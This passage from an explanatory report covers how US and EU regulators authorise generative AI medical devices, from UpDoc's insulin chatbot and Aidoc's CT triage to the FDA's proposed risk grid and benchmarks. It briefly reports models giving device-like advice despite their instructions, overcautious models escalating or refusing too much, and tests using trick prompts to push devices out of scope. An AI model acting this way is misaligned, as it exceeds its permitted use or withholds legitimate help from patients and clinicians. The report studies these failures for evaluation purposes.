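"Normal" is a short output, but it rules out every disease that the X-ray might show. A test set may contain few examples of a rare disease, so a high overall sensitivity could hide the fact that the software consistently misses it. Allowing the software to decline to report unfamiliar images reduces this risk only if it can detect which images are unfamiliar.

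On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026), a company in Berlin, announced a class IIb certificate for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist still reads each examination that the software does not report as normal. Vara says that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, although European programmes often have two people read each one.

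The company cites PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women, as an important part of its evidence. But the company also says that radiologists had worked with its software in the preceding years, so the study is only indirect evidence about examinations that nobody reads. Neither the announcement nor the company's longer account gives the share of cancers that the software would report as normal.

Vara relies on monitoring instead of individual review. Its system tracks equipment changes, cancer detection and the share of women recalled at each site, and returns a site to full radiologist reading if the figures move outside set limits. The company says this provides the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require, but this is its own reading of the law, as those requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The monitoring can quickly detect a problem with a new mammography machine, but a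 cancer in an unread examination may not be found until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening.

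## Which generative functions have regulators authorised, and on what evidence?

The FDA has cleared an insulin product whose maker says it uses a language model to communicate with patients, and several imaging products built on foundation models but limited to fixed outputs. Software that drafts a free-text report from an image, such as program C, appears to have received only breakthrough designation in the United States. Companies announce these clearances and designations in similar language, although they permit very different things.

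| Status | What it permits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Sale in the US for the cleared use | UpDoc, Aidoc's CT triage |
| Breakthrough designation | Closer contact with the FDA and priority review, but no sale | Cognita, Aidoc's First Read, Harrison.ai, RecovryAI |
| Place in the TEMPO pilot | Supply to some patients while the FDA holds off enforcing certain requirements | Limbic |
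| CE mark | Sale across the EU for the stated purpose | Prof. Valmed |

The FDA's public list does not provide a reliable count of generative devices. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* quotes the agency as planning to "explore methods to identify and tag" devices that use foundation models. Without such tags, readers have to check each device's summary, and UpDoc's summary shows that even this may not be enough.

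### UpDoc and the insulin protocol

Many people with type 2 diabetes need their insulin dose adjusted repeatedly until their blood sugar settles. Doctors usually do this at clinic visits three to six months apart. UpDoc, software from a California company of the same name, adjusts the dose between visits. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025 for prescription use in adults, in the same category as drug dose calculators.

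The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the product's cloud software as having two parts, a Conversation Service (also called the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service.

1. A clinician enters a treatment plan in a web portal. It sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target, the rule for changing the dose and the response to readings that are too high or too low.
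2. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and the insulin actually taken, by filling in the app, typing in a chat or speaking. A connected glucose meter can also send readings directly.
3. The software calculates the next dose from these data under the clinician's rule. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, one adjustment cannot exceed 20%.
4. The patient receives the new instruction, and the clinician can see the history of readings and doses.

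The software does not diagnose symptoms. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the plan may require a different dose, or lock the system and tell the patient to seek medical attention. Any other symptom locks the system.

Neither FDA document mentions a language model, but in its announcement of 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026) called the product the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". The consultancy Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), was at first unsure whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or to a newer one. Two law firms, McGuireWoods and Steptoe, link it to the December letter, Steptoe in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. Press reports from 2024 said that UpDoc used OpenAI's GPT-4 and models from Google, but the FDA's record does not specify the model,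 version or settings.

It appears that the language model handles the conversation and the fixed protocol sets the dose. This inference is strong because the FDA authorised a list of future changes on the condition that the dosing logic stays "deterministic", meaning that the same data always produce the same dose.

### What UpDoc had to show

UpDoc's predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which also calculates a patient's next insulin dose from a plan that a clinician has set up. Patients enter their data into d-Nav by keypad. UpDoc's submission presented voice and chat as additional ways to enter the same kind of data, and the FDA agreed that the two products were substantially equivalent, so UpDoc did not have to go through the De Novo route despite its conversational interface.

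The company tested the software and its cybersecurity, and studied whether patients and clinicians could carry out the critical tasks safely. The published summary states, "No clinical testing was performed." It doesn't report the number of participants in the usability study or any error rates.

This is reasonable evidence for the dose calculation, because an engineer can work out the right dose for any set of inputs and check that the software returns it. It is much weaker evidence for the conversation. Innolitics argues that the main danger is now a model that extracts the wrong facts from what the patient says, rather than one that invents an insulin dose.

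If a patient reports a blood sugar of 60 mg/dL, which is too low, and the software records 160, a rule that should have cut the dose may raise it instead. The 20% limit would keep a 20-unit dose from rising above 24 units at first, but a second mistaken increase could take it to 28.8 units, 44% above the original dose. This is less likely because the protocol averages several readings before it changes a dose, the clinician sets a maximum, and patients with a connected meter don't have to speak their readings.

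A missed symptom could be harder to contain, because the lock works only if the conversational software records the symptom. The software could miss a patient mentioning in passing, while talking about breakfast, that they felt shaky. UpDoc may well have tested for this. Outsiders can check from the public documents that the lock exists, but the documents don't report how often the software misses or mishears something.

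### The company's description and the cleared use

UpDoc's announcement describes agents that complete tasks autonomously for clinicians, including "adjusting medications, facilitating lab orders, coordinating with care teams and more". The cleared use is narrower. It covers insulin instructions for type 2 diabetes and related safety messages, such as telling the patient to eat something sweet or contact the clinic, but not laboratory orders.

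The wider platform may still be lawful, because a function that only sends an order the doctor has already approved might not count as a device. But "FDA-cleared platform" does not mean that the agency reviewed everything the platform does.

Sharif Vakili, the company's chief executive and a primary care doctor, gave a more modest account in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*. He said that the physician authorises the adjustments for each patient beforehand and that the agent may not go beyond them. He added that physicians were still double-checking the system in its first deployments.

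### A trial of an earlier system

The company also cites a randomised trial that its founders led at Stanford. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023), Nayak, Vakili and colleagues assigned 32 adults to ordinary care or to a voice assistant on an Amazon smart speaker, and followed them for eight weeks.

| Outcome | Voice assistant (16 people) | Ordinary care (16 people) |
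|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached the blood sugar goal | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

The share of people who reached the goal differed between the groups by 56 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21 to 91). Even a 21-point difference would matter to patients. However, blood sugar got worse in the ordinary-care group, which may have exaggerated the benefit, and participants reported most of the data themselves.

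The trial is evidence for the treatment model, in which software frequently adjusts insulin under a doctor's plan, but not for the language model, because the voice assistant it tested was "rules based and deterministic" and ran on Amazon's Alexa. The trial also did not test the cleared product. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that the research system "wasn't UpDoc at that time", and DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) notes that the company was founded three months after the trial ended.

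Nayak and colleagues did not compare the assistant with another insulin app either, so they could not tell whether talking to the software helped. The frequent dose adjustments are enough to explain most of the result, and d-Nav can make them from typed readings.

### Foundation models with fixed outputs

A company can also use a foundation model without using it to generate text. On 7 January 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared software from Aidoc that checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 urgent findings, including appendicitis, a blocked bowel and an injured spleen. Aidoc fine-tuned a foundation model for this task and then locked it. The software outputs a flag for each suspected finding, with a low-quality preview image labelled as not for diagnosis.

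Aidoc's product is triage software of the type that the FDA created for ContaCT in 2018. Its predicate was an earlier Aidoc product that flags tears in the aorta and is also built on a foundation model. Using one therefore raised no new question, and Aidoc could test the product much as any maker of program A would.

Aidoc's study used 1,769 archived scans from six US sites, and three senior radiologists provided the reference standard. Each finding had 280 test cases, about half of them positive, and many scans were used for more than one finding. Sensitivity ranged from 94.0% for obstructing kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injuries, and specificity from 95.7% to 99.3%. These are the company's own results, but it had set the pass marks in advance and kept its developers from seeing the test scans.

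Aidoc's published summary does not describe the data used to train the foundation model. This matters less for fixed outputs, because an examiner can count errors on new scans regardless of the training data. The summary also lists the patients' age and sex and the make of scanner but does not give accuracy for each group, a gap that many older devices share.

Results for each finding also understate how often a radiologist will see a false alarm. If the 11 specificities held for ordinary scans and the errors were independent, the chance that a scan with none of the findings would get no flags is the product of all 11:

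0.985 × 0.957 × 0.978 × … × 0.964 ≈ 0.76

About 24% of such scans would then have at least one false flag, although no single finding has a false-alarm rate above 4.3%. The true share could be much lower if several errors occur on the same difficult scans. Aidoc could have calculated that share from its study, and a hospital would find it more useful than some of the figures in the summary.

DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the US imaging company RadNet, took the same approach to chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the product, cleared in September, uses a foundation model to detect and locate findings in four categories, including abnormalities of the space around the lung, such as a pneumothorax. The company says that European customers already use the same underlying model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year,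 though this figure doesn't measure accuracy.

DeepHealth also expects the model to speed up development of further findings and, in time, "intelligent interactive experiences". The clearance covers only the four categories, so each extension would need its own regulatory assessment.

### Draft reports in a fixed vocabulary

The FDA has cleared a product that drafts structured reports from breast ultrasound images. DeepHealth announced the clearance on 30 July (Axente, *DeepHealth Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound*, 2026). According to HLTH's *DeepHealth Secures FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Automation* (2026), the software detects and characterises lesions and generates a structured draft report. DeepHealth validated it in a multi-reader study.

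The descriptions follow BI-RADS, an American College of Radiology standard that gives radiologists a fixed list of terms for a lesion's shape, edges and other features, and a numbered scale for how suspicious it is. An examiner can therefore compare each entry with an expert's choice from the same list. For testing, the document is closer to a set of fixed outputs than to the generated report it may resemble.

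Breast ultrasound suits this method because the task is narrow and radiologists had long since agreed on the vocabulary. There is no equally complete list of what a general chest X-ray report might need to include.

### Free-text drafts from images

Cognita received breakthrough designation in March 2026, Aidoc's First Read in June and Harrison.ai in November, all for software that drafts radiology reports from images. These are the closest real counterparts to program C.

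To obtain the designation, a developer must persuade the FDA that the device could reasonably be expected to improve the diagnosis or treatment of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition, and that it meets a further criterion, such as using breakthrough technology. The developer does not have to complete the study that would support a sale first. The FDA does not normally announce designations before it authorises a device, so the public usually learns of them from the companies, which choose what scope and performance data to release. These data have not been through the review required for clearance.

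A breakthrough device still needs FDA authorisation before it can be sold. Aidoc's CT triage product received the designation on 7 August 2025, according to Imaging Technology News (2026), and the FDA cleared it five months later, after reviewing the study of 1,769 scans. First Read could take longer, because the triage product had a close predicate and its accuracy could be summarised in 11 pairs of numbers.

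None of the three drafting products appears to have been authorised by early December 2026. Innolitics's *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June, only two through De Novo requests. Those two requests created device types for neurological classification and burn assessment, so the first drafting product would still have had to cite another device as its predicate or establish a new device type through De Novo.

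### RecovryAI, Limbic and the TEMPO pilot

RecovryAI, which is developing a chatbot to support patients recovering from surgery, also has a breakthrough designation. Unlike a draft report, the chatbot's text is not corrected by a radiologist before a patient acts on it. The designation gives the company more of the FDA's attention while it works out how to show that the chatbot is safe, but does not allow it to sell a version that needs authorisation.

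The FDA has selected Limbic, a British company that makes AI software for mental health care, for TEMPO, a pilot for digital health devices that the agency announced in December 2025. TEMPO runs alongside ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions according to patients' results. A participating manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while it supplies the device through ACCESS and reports patients' outcomes.

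Through the pilot, Limbic could reach American patients before the FDA has decided whether its product is safe and effective. RecovryAI's designation alone would not allow this. Early access may be worthwhile because the pilot could produce outcome data that device makers rarely collect. It is still a form of enforcement discretion, and patients and clinics should not mistake it for approval.

The stakes are higher in mental health than in most fields because there is little precedent. Steptoe reported in July that none of the AI devices the FDA had authorised was for mental health. In a conversation about depression, the words themselves may be the treatment, and the software has no equivalent of the number to calculate and the range to stay within that an insulin protocol provides.

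### Prof. Valmed in the European Union

The EU has gone further, allowing a product that answers clinicians' open questions. Prof. Valmed, a German product that uses a language model, received a CE mark as a class IIb device in 2025. It retrieves passages from a curated collection of medical documents and bases its answers on them, so clinicians can look up the sources.

A notified body had to assess the software before issuing the certificate, but the public cannot easily see the manufacturer's clinical evidence. EU law requires manufacturers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices, but not for class IIb software. The certificate is good evidence that a language model answering free-text questions can pass a European assessment, but a hospital cannot learn from it how often the answers are wrong or how the notified body judged the error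 rate acceptable.

Limiting the sources the model retrieves from keeps out unreliable websites, and citations let a doctor check a surprising claim. But the model can still leave out an exception that applies to the patient, and citations help less with omissions, which are also a problem in draft reports.

### Where the authorised products put the limit

Each of the cleared US products prevents the model from making an open-ended clinical decision, but they apply the limit at different points. UpDoc allows a free conversation but takes the dose from a calculation. In Aidoc's product, a very general model can affect only 11 flags. DeepHealth's breast software produces a report from terms that radiologists had already defined. These limits allowed the companies to cite older devices as predicates and use familiar tests. Prof. Valmed is the exception, because it limits what the model reads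 but leaves the answer open.

Innolitics advises other developers who want to avoid a De Novo request to copy UpDoc's structure, which puts a conversational layer over fixed clinical logic. The maker of program C could follow part of that advice. Tested detectors could identify findings, a language model could turn them into sentences, and the software could then check those sentences against the detectors' results. But the draft would include only findings that had a detector, and much of the appeal of a vision-language model is that it might describe findings that no detector covers.

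Steptoe expects later companies to give the model "a little more of the decision" with each new product. This is plausible under the 510(k) route because each device has to resemble only its predicate. A series of small changes could therefore lead to a device very different from a dose calculator, unless the FDA rejects one of the comparisons.

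## Should generative devices be examined as clinicians are?

UpDoc and the other cleared US products limit the model's decisions enough that familiar tests can cover them. In August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it might evaluate devices with more open output. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes an approach inspired by how doctors qualify. The maker would first run the device through standard tests, much as medical students take examinations, and then confirm that it performs well with real or realistic patients.

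The paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. The FDA states that the paper proposes no policy changes and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that many companies had expected draft guidance and that formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA moved just as gradually on AI devices in general, publishing a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. Meanwhile, it made policy through individual decisions, accepting the first change control plans as early as 2020, before it had guidance on them or express authority from Congress. The maker of program C may likewise learn the FDA's standard from the first clearance of a similar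 product.

### Two committee meetings

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative devices in November 2024. According to the FDA's summary, Dr Badano outlined the three evaluation methods that later appeared in the paper with Garcia: benchmarks, expert review and grading by another model.

Participants disagreed about whether and where the FDA should get involved, RAPS reported. Written comments after the meeting showed the same split. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the industry group AdvaMed thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market.

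In November 2025 the committee turned to digital mental health devices, according to MedTech Dive. The discussion paper followed nine months later.

### Why test for competence?

The FDA usually expects makers to test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. For generative devices, it thinks the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A chatbot that asks about 20 symptoms, each present or absent, could receive more than a million combinations of answers (2²⁰), even without counting differences in age, medicines or the patient's wording.

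According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency reasons that doctors face the same variety, and nobody tests them on every patient they might meet. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to makers of such devices, so it has a stake in the outcome, but its account of the FDA's paper is detailed.

The FDA cites three works behind the idea: an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and an article by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). It says two recent works, apparently those from 2026, conclude that generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque for current device regulation.

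Broad, adaptive and opaque systems are hard to assess with the usual tests. A broad system has too many uses to sample, an adaptive one may change after the test, and an opaque one gives the examiner little to inspect except its behaviour. The two works propose regulation modelled on medical training, with licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

The FDA has borrowed much of this method but has not accepted that device law is inadequate. It would still authorise a product for a stated use, whereas a medical licence is general. A newly licensed doctor may legally treat almost any condition and uses professional judgment to decide when to refer a patient. The tests that the FDA describes also include no obvious equivalent of public reporting.

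### The two-axis risk grid

The amount of testing would depend on the function's risk, which the FDA proposes to assess by how independently the function acts and how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence.

| Position | What the function does | Example |
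|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information without pointing to an action | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event |
| Informational, action-directing | Points the user towards a particular action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised | Takes a step in the patient's care under a clinician's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a doctor oversees |
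| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Takes such a step without supervision | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat |

The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences. Innolitics places advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust an insulin dose, ranks high even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, where a mistake could cause fatal bleeding.

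The FDA may rank a function higher on the consequences axis if its users cannot check the output. This could apply to many functions intended for patients. It could also apply to software that takes measurements or processes signals, because even a clinician often cannot verify the basis for a reading.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, less oversight makes it more likely that a wrong output will cause harm. But the probability also depends on how often the software is wrong:

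chance that an error reaches the patient = chance of an error × chance that nobody stops it

Suppose a supervised program makes a serious error in 2% of reports and its reviewers stop 60% of those errors. Errors reach 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8%, of patients. An autonomous program that is wrong in 0.1% of reports ranks higher on the activity axis, but its errors reach only 0.1% of patients. Leaving the error rate out of the grid is reasonable if the FDA uses the grid to decide how much testing a device needs, because nobody knows the rate until the maker tests the device. But the grid would be a poor way to judge which of two tested products is safer.

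### Programs B and C on the grid

The FDA's examples suggest the following positions for programs B and C.

| Version of the program | Activity | Consequences of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| B condenses the radiologist's findings | Non-directive | Limited to severe, depending on what it leaves out |
| B adds the one diagnosis that a guideline supports | Non-directive, or action-directing if it names the next step | Depends on the disease |
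| B directs an emergency team to treat at once | Action-directing | Severe |
| C drafts findings for a radiologist to sign | Non-directive, or supervised action if the draft assigns a diagnosis | Severe if it misses a large pneumothorax |
| C issues the report without a radiologist | Probably fully autonomous action | Severe |

The basic version of B may not belong on the grid, because the FDA intends the grid for devices and this version may not be one.

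Program C is hard to place on the activity axis, even with a radiologist signing every report. Crowell & Moring list assigning a clinical diagnosis among the actions that software might take. The words "large left pneumothorax" in a draft could count either as information for the radiologist or as a diagnosis awaiting approval. These readings put C two positions apart, although the software and the radiologist's job are the same in both.

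### Why "talk to your doctor" changes little

The FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it never uses a word like "recommend".

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman with diabetes that, based on her readings, she should take 24 units of insulin tonight instead of 20, and that she should talk to her doctor. She can take the new dose before she reaches anyone, and the advice to talk to her doctor does not withdraw the dose recommendation. That advice could reduce the risk if patients called before changing their dose, but the maker would need evidence that they do.

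A disclaimer may therefore matter less for placing a product on the grid than for determining its intended use. It is some evidence of what the maker wants the product to do, but placement on the grid depends on what the output leads people to do.

The chatbot could leave out the dose and tell her only to contact her clinic today. That is safer, but it still directs an action and can be wrong. The FDA would count both unnecessary referrals and missed emergencies as errors.

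Another difficulty is that conversations can drift. A patient may begin by asking what long-acting insulin is and end by asking how much to inject. The FDA is therefore considering whole conversations that follow realistic paths, because the first answer alone could make the product look less risky than it is.

### What the grid leaves undecided

According to Covington, the FDA does not explain which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III. Software that recommends treatment to patients is generally a device, but the maker of a chatbot that gives advice about poison ivy cannot tell from its low position on the grid whether to expect an FDA review, an exemption or enforcement discretion.

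The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has nearly the opposite worry about classes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports the two axes but does not want them to become "a de facto new classification system". It argues that existing law already determines a device's class, whether it has a predicate and which route it must take, and that the grid should guide risk management and the amount of evidence.

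The FDA could address both concerns about evidence by publishing the minimum testing it expects in each region of the grid and leaving the device's class to existing law. That would not settle which functions are devices, a question Covington and the Chamber both want answered first.

The Chamber also objects that nobody can reliably tell non-directive output from action-directing output. It accepts the FDA's point about disclaimers but asks for positive criteria and worked examples. Without them, two companies could describe similar products differently, and reviewers would have no common standard. It adds that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design around the categories instead of the risks. Program C's uncertain position supports this objection, and makers of imaging software already have a reason to present diagnostic products as triage.

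The Chamber is less persuasive on human review. It wants the consequences axis to account for any qualified reviewer between the output and the clinical action. A reviewer reduces risk, but the experiments on automation bias show that clinicians often follow wrong advice. The FDA would need evidence of how many errors reviewers catch before giving a maker much credit for human review.

### The ten benchmark elements

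Testing would begin with benchmarks, which can cover many cases without involving patients. The FDA proposes ten elements, which Innolitics sets out. A maker would choose those relevant to its device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | How quickly the device escalates as a case develops, and whether it reassures or alarms people wrongly |
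| Safety | Staying within scope | Whether trick prompts, emotional pressure or long conversations draw it outside its intended use, and whether it refuses too much |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | Whether it defers to a clinician when it should, and avoids false confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and accuracy in the task | Current guidelines, drug interactions, reasons not to give a treatment, and patients with special needs |
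| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Whether it asks useful questions, considers enough diagnoses and avoids settling on one too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language and the risk of automation bias |
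| Generalisability | Consistency | Results across repeated runs, rewording, changes in the order of information and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Carrying out tasks in several steps | Whether it plans safely, notices errors in the tools it uses and gets human approval before irreversible actions |

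The safety tests penalise overcaution because a device that escalated every patient would otherwise score well. Cortico, a Canadian company that automates medical records, tested 20 models on summaries of patients' symptoms and reports that the safest missed 2% of the cases needing prompt attention and unnecessarily escalated 28% of the benign ones. That model would score 98% on a benchmark that counted only missed cases. But if 50 of 1,000 patients needed prompt attention, it would miss one of them and needlessly escalate 266 of the other 950.

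Those percentages are weak evidence about the models themselves. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* acknowledges that AI models, including some in the ranking, wrote the reference answers, and that clinicians have not finished checking them. The models also could not ask follow-up questions, so the test did not measure how well they gather information.

The test of scope resembles the experiment by Weissman and colleagues, in which models gave device-like advice despite their instructions. An examiner would also need to include ordinary requests that the device should answer, because otherwise it could pass by refusing everything.

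The ten elements suit a chatbot better than program C. Consistency, subgroup results and measurement clearly apply to a draft report. But C's main risks are missing a finding on an image and leaving one out of the text, and no element specifically covers either. The maker would have to test for both under the broad heading of accuracy in the task.

### How the benchmarks would work

The FDA would want the maker to test the final product as set up for its users, not just the foundation model. Instructions, filters and the documents a product retrieves can all change its answers. Program C's maker therefore could not rely on the underlying model's score on a medical licensing exam.

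The device's maker would fix its methods and pass marks in advance. It would take its scoring rules from clinical guidelines or have experts validate them. Graders, even if they were language models, would be independent of both the maker and the foundation model's developer.

Innolitics thinks the FDA is open to shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products on the same tests. But the FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks, besides being open to contamination, may not represent real patients and can lose value as they become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score near the top.

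Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation. In device development, verification checks that a product meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it meets users' needs. The new terms could confuse companies whose quality systems already use the old ones.

Lenz's more serious objection is that the FDA does not discuss how to write requirements for a product with varied outputs. A maker derives its pass marks from these requirements. Program A's maker can require a sensitivity above 85%, but a chatbot's maker cannot use "gives safe advice" as a requirement until it has defined unsafe answers and decided how many it will tolerate. Lenz suggests addressing how to write requirements before discussing risk and testing. The ten elements do not resolve this question, since they list subjects for the examination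 without a pass mark.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that good benchmark results may not carry over to clinical use. It describes five ways to confirm performance, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on past patients' data, with synthetic cases added where real ones are scarce. This suits program C, because the old X-rays already exist. It suits a chatbot less well, because a past patient cannot answer a new question.
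2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs on current patients but staff do not see its output. This would expose C to the clinic's actual scanners and its blurred images, but not show how radiologists respond to the drafts.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors present cases to the device. They can answer unexpected questions, and several can play the same case in different ways. They are still working from cases that somebody wrote.
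4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, with or without knowing where it came from. Concealing the source helps prevent their opinion of AI from affecting the grades.
5. A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, can measure what users do with the output and what happens to patients.

The FDA says confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". Lenz considers all five methods reasonable and notes that makers have used them for other devices. The Chamber asks for examples of when a shadow deployment would be enough.

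None of the five is explicitly a reader study. A retrospective evaluation could include one, and program C's should. Otherwise the maker could show that the drafts are accurate without finding out whether radiologists who use them miss more findings.

### Comparing the device with a panel or a median clinician

Many clinical questions have more than one acceptable answer, so a test needs a standard other than a single correct answer. The FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with "a median clinician in practice".

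Comparing a device with doctors could lead to a different verdict from judging it against an expert panel's standard. Suppose the panel finds that five doctors give seriously wrong advice in 2%, 3%, 4%, 7% and 9% of a set of cases. A device that gives seriously wrong advice in 4% of them matches the median doctor, but it still falls short of the panel's standard in one case out of 25.

The panel is more useful for finding errors because it gives graders a basis for judging each answer, but the median clinician is a better guide to how many errors to accept. Digital Health Insights raises the question of what "good enough" should mean for software when human clinicians also make mistakes. Requiring perfection could keep out a device that is safer than ordinary care.

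A device that matches the median doctor could still leave some patients worse off if it replaced all five doctors, because two of them are better than the device. A patient who cannot see any doctor might benefit from a device that is somewhat worse than the median. Program C works with a radiologist, so the most relevant comparison is between radiologists with and without its draft.

The comparison also needs many cases. Suppose that the device and the median clinician both make serious errors in 4% of cases, and the maker wants to show that the device is no more than two percentage points worse. With separate groups of cases, a standard formula for an 80% chance of success is

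*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the error rate and *d* is the permitted difference. With *p* = 0.04 and *d* = 0.02, *n* is about 1,500 cases in each group. Giving both the same cases could reduce the number. The FDA concedes that some of its proposed studies may not have enough cases for traditional measures of effectiveness, and it asks how makers should set the sample size.

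### Does passing an examination predict safe performance?

An examination covers a small part of medicine, and examiners infer a candidate's competence in the rest. This inference is reasonable for doctors partly because medical students spend years with patients under supervision and their abilities tend to be correlated. For example, someone who can calculate a drug dose for a patient with kidney failure can almost certainly tell left from right.

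Software can fail in less predictable places than a clinician. A model may answer a difficult question about lung disease and then put a pneumothorax on the wrong side. In research cited by Garcia and colleagues, models that did well on licensing questions struggled with more realistic consultations. A model may also have seen far more of the exam questions during training than any student could.

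A hidden weakness in a device can also affect more patients than one in a doctor. A doctor's blind spot affects that doctor's patients, and colleagues may notice it, but a product used in a thousand clinics has the same blind spot in all of them.

Software is easier to examine than a clinician in some ways. A maker can test it on 10,000 cases, repeat each one in different words and run the whole set again after every change. If two hospitals use the same version with the same settings, a result from one copy also applies to the other, whereas one doctor's result never applies to another doctor. Examiners therefore don't have to infer as much from a short test.

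The analogy with clinicians supports broad testing followed by supervised use, but it does not justify treating an examination pass as proof of general competence. Failing a benchmark is a good reason to keep a device away from patients, while passing is a reason to begin clinical confirmation, which has to provide most of the evidence for safe use. The FDA's proposal allows for this approach, provided the agency requires more than a retrospective evaluation for high-risk devices.

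The Chamber, representing industry, reaches a similar conclusion. It objects to claims of generalised "competency" and wants makers to test specific tasks, such as collecting relevant information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Task-specific testing fits device law better, because the maker still has to state what the product is for. It is less helpful for a product meant to answer any clinical question, since the maker cannot list every task.

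The analogy also raises a legal problem, because states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products and not the practice of medicine. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices capable of performing a doctor's duties. The concern is weaker for a device with a narrow intended use, which the FDA can evaluate as a product, than for one that a company presents as a general substitute for a doctor.

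### What the public comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, by the count in RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice varied widely. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

Provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The experiments on clinician review support them, because a doctor checking one answer at a time cannot measure a rare error that a maker could find by testing thousands of cases. But a hospital also chooses where to use a device and how to train its staff, so it cannot leave everything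 to the maker. The American Medical Association has separately called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

ATA Action, the advocacy group for telehealth companies, also asked for manufacturer accountability, although such companies might be expected to resist greater responsibility for makers. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that the group also supports change control plans and joint federal and state "sandboxes", which are usually supervised trials under relaxed rules. State involvement could help with the licensing problem, since the FDA has no power to license clinicians.

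The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model companies, opposed any presumption that tools for patients are riskier. It contrasted software that prepares information for a future appointment with software that recommends an immediate change in medication. The two belong at different positions on the grid. The FDA's concern still applies to both, because a patient is less able than a doctor to notice an error, but with the first a doctor has time to catch it.

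The American Hospital Association also submitted recommendations on 19 October, the closing date, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). Generation Patient, a patient group, had already called in MedTech Dive for more oversight of chatbots.

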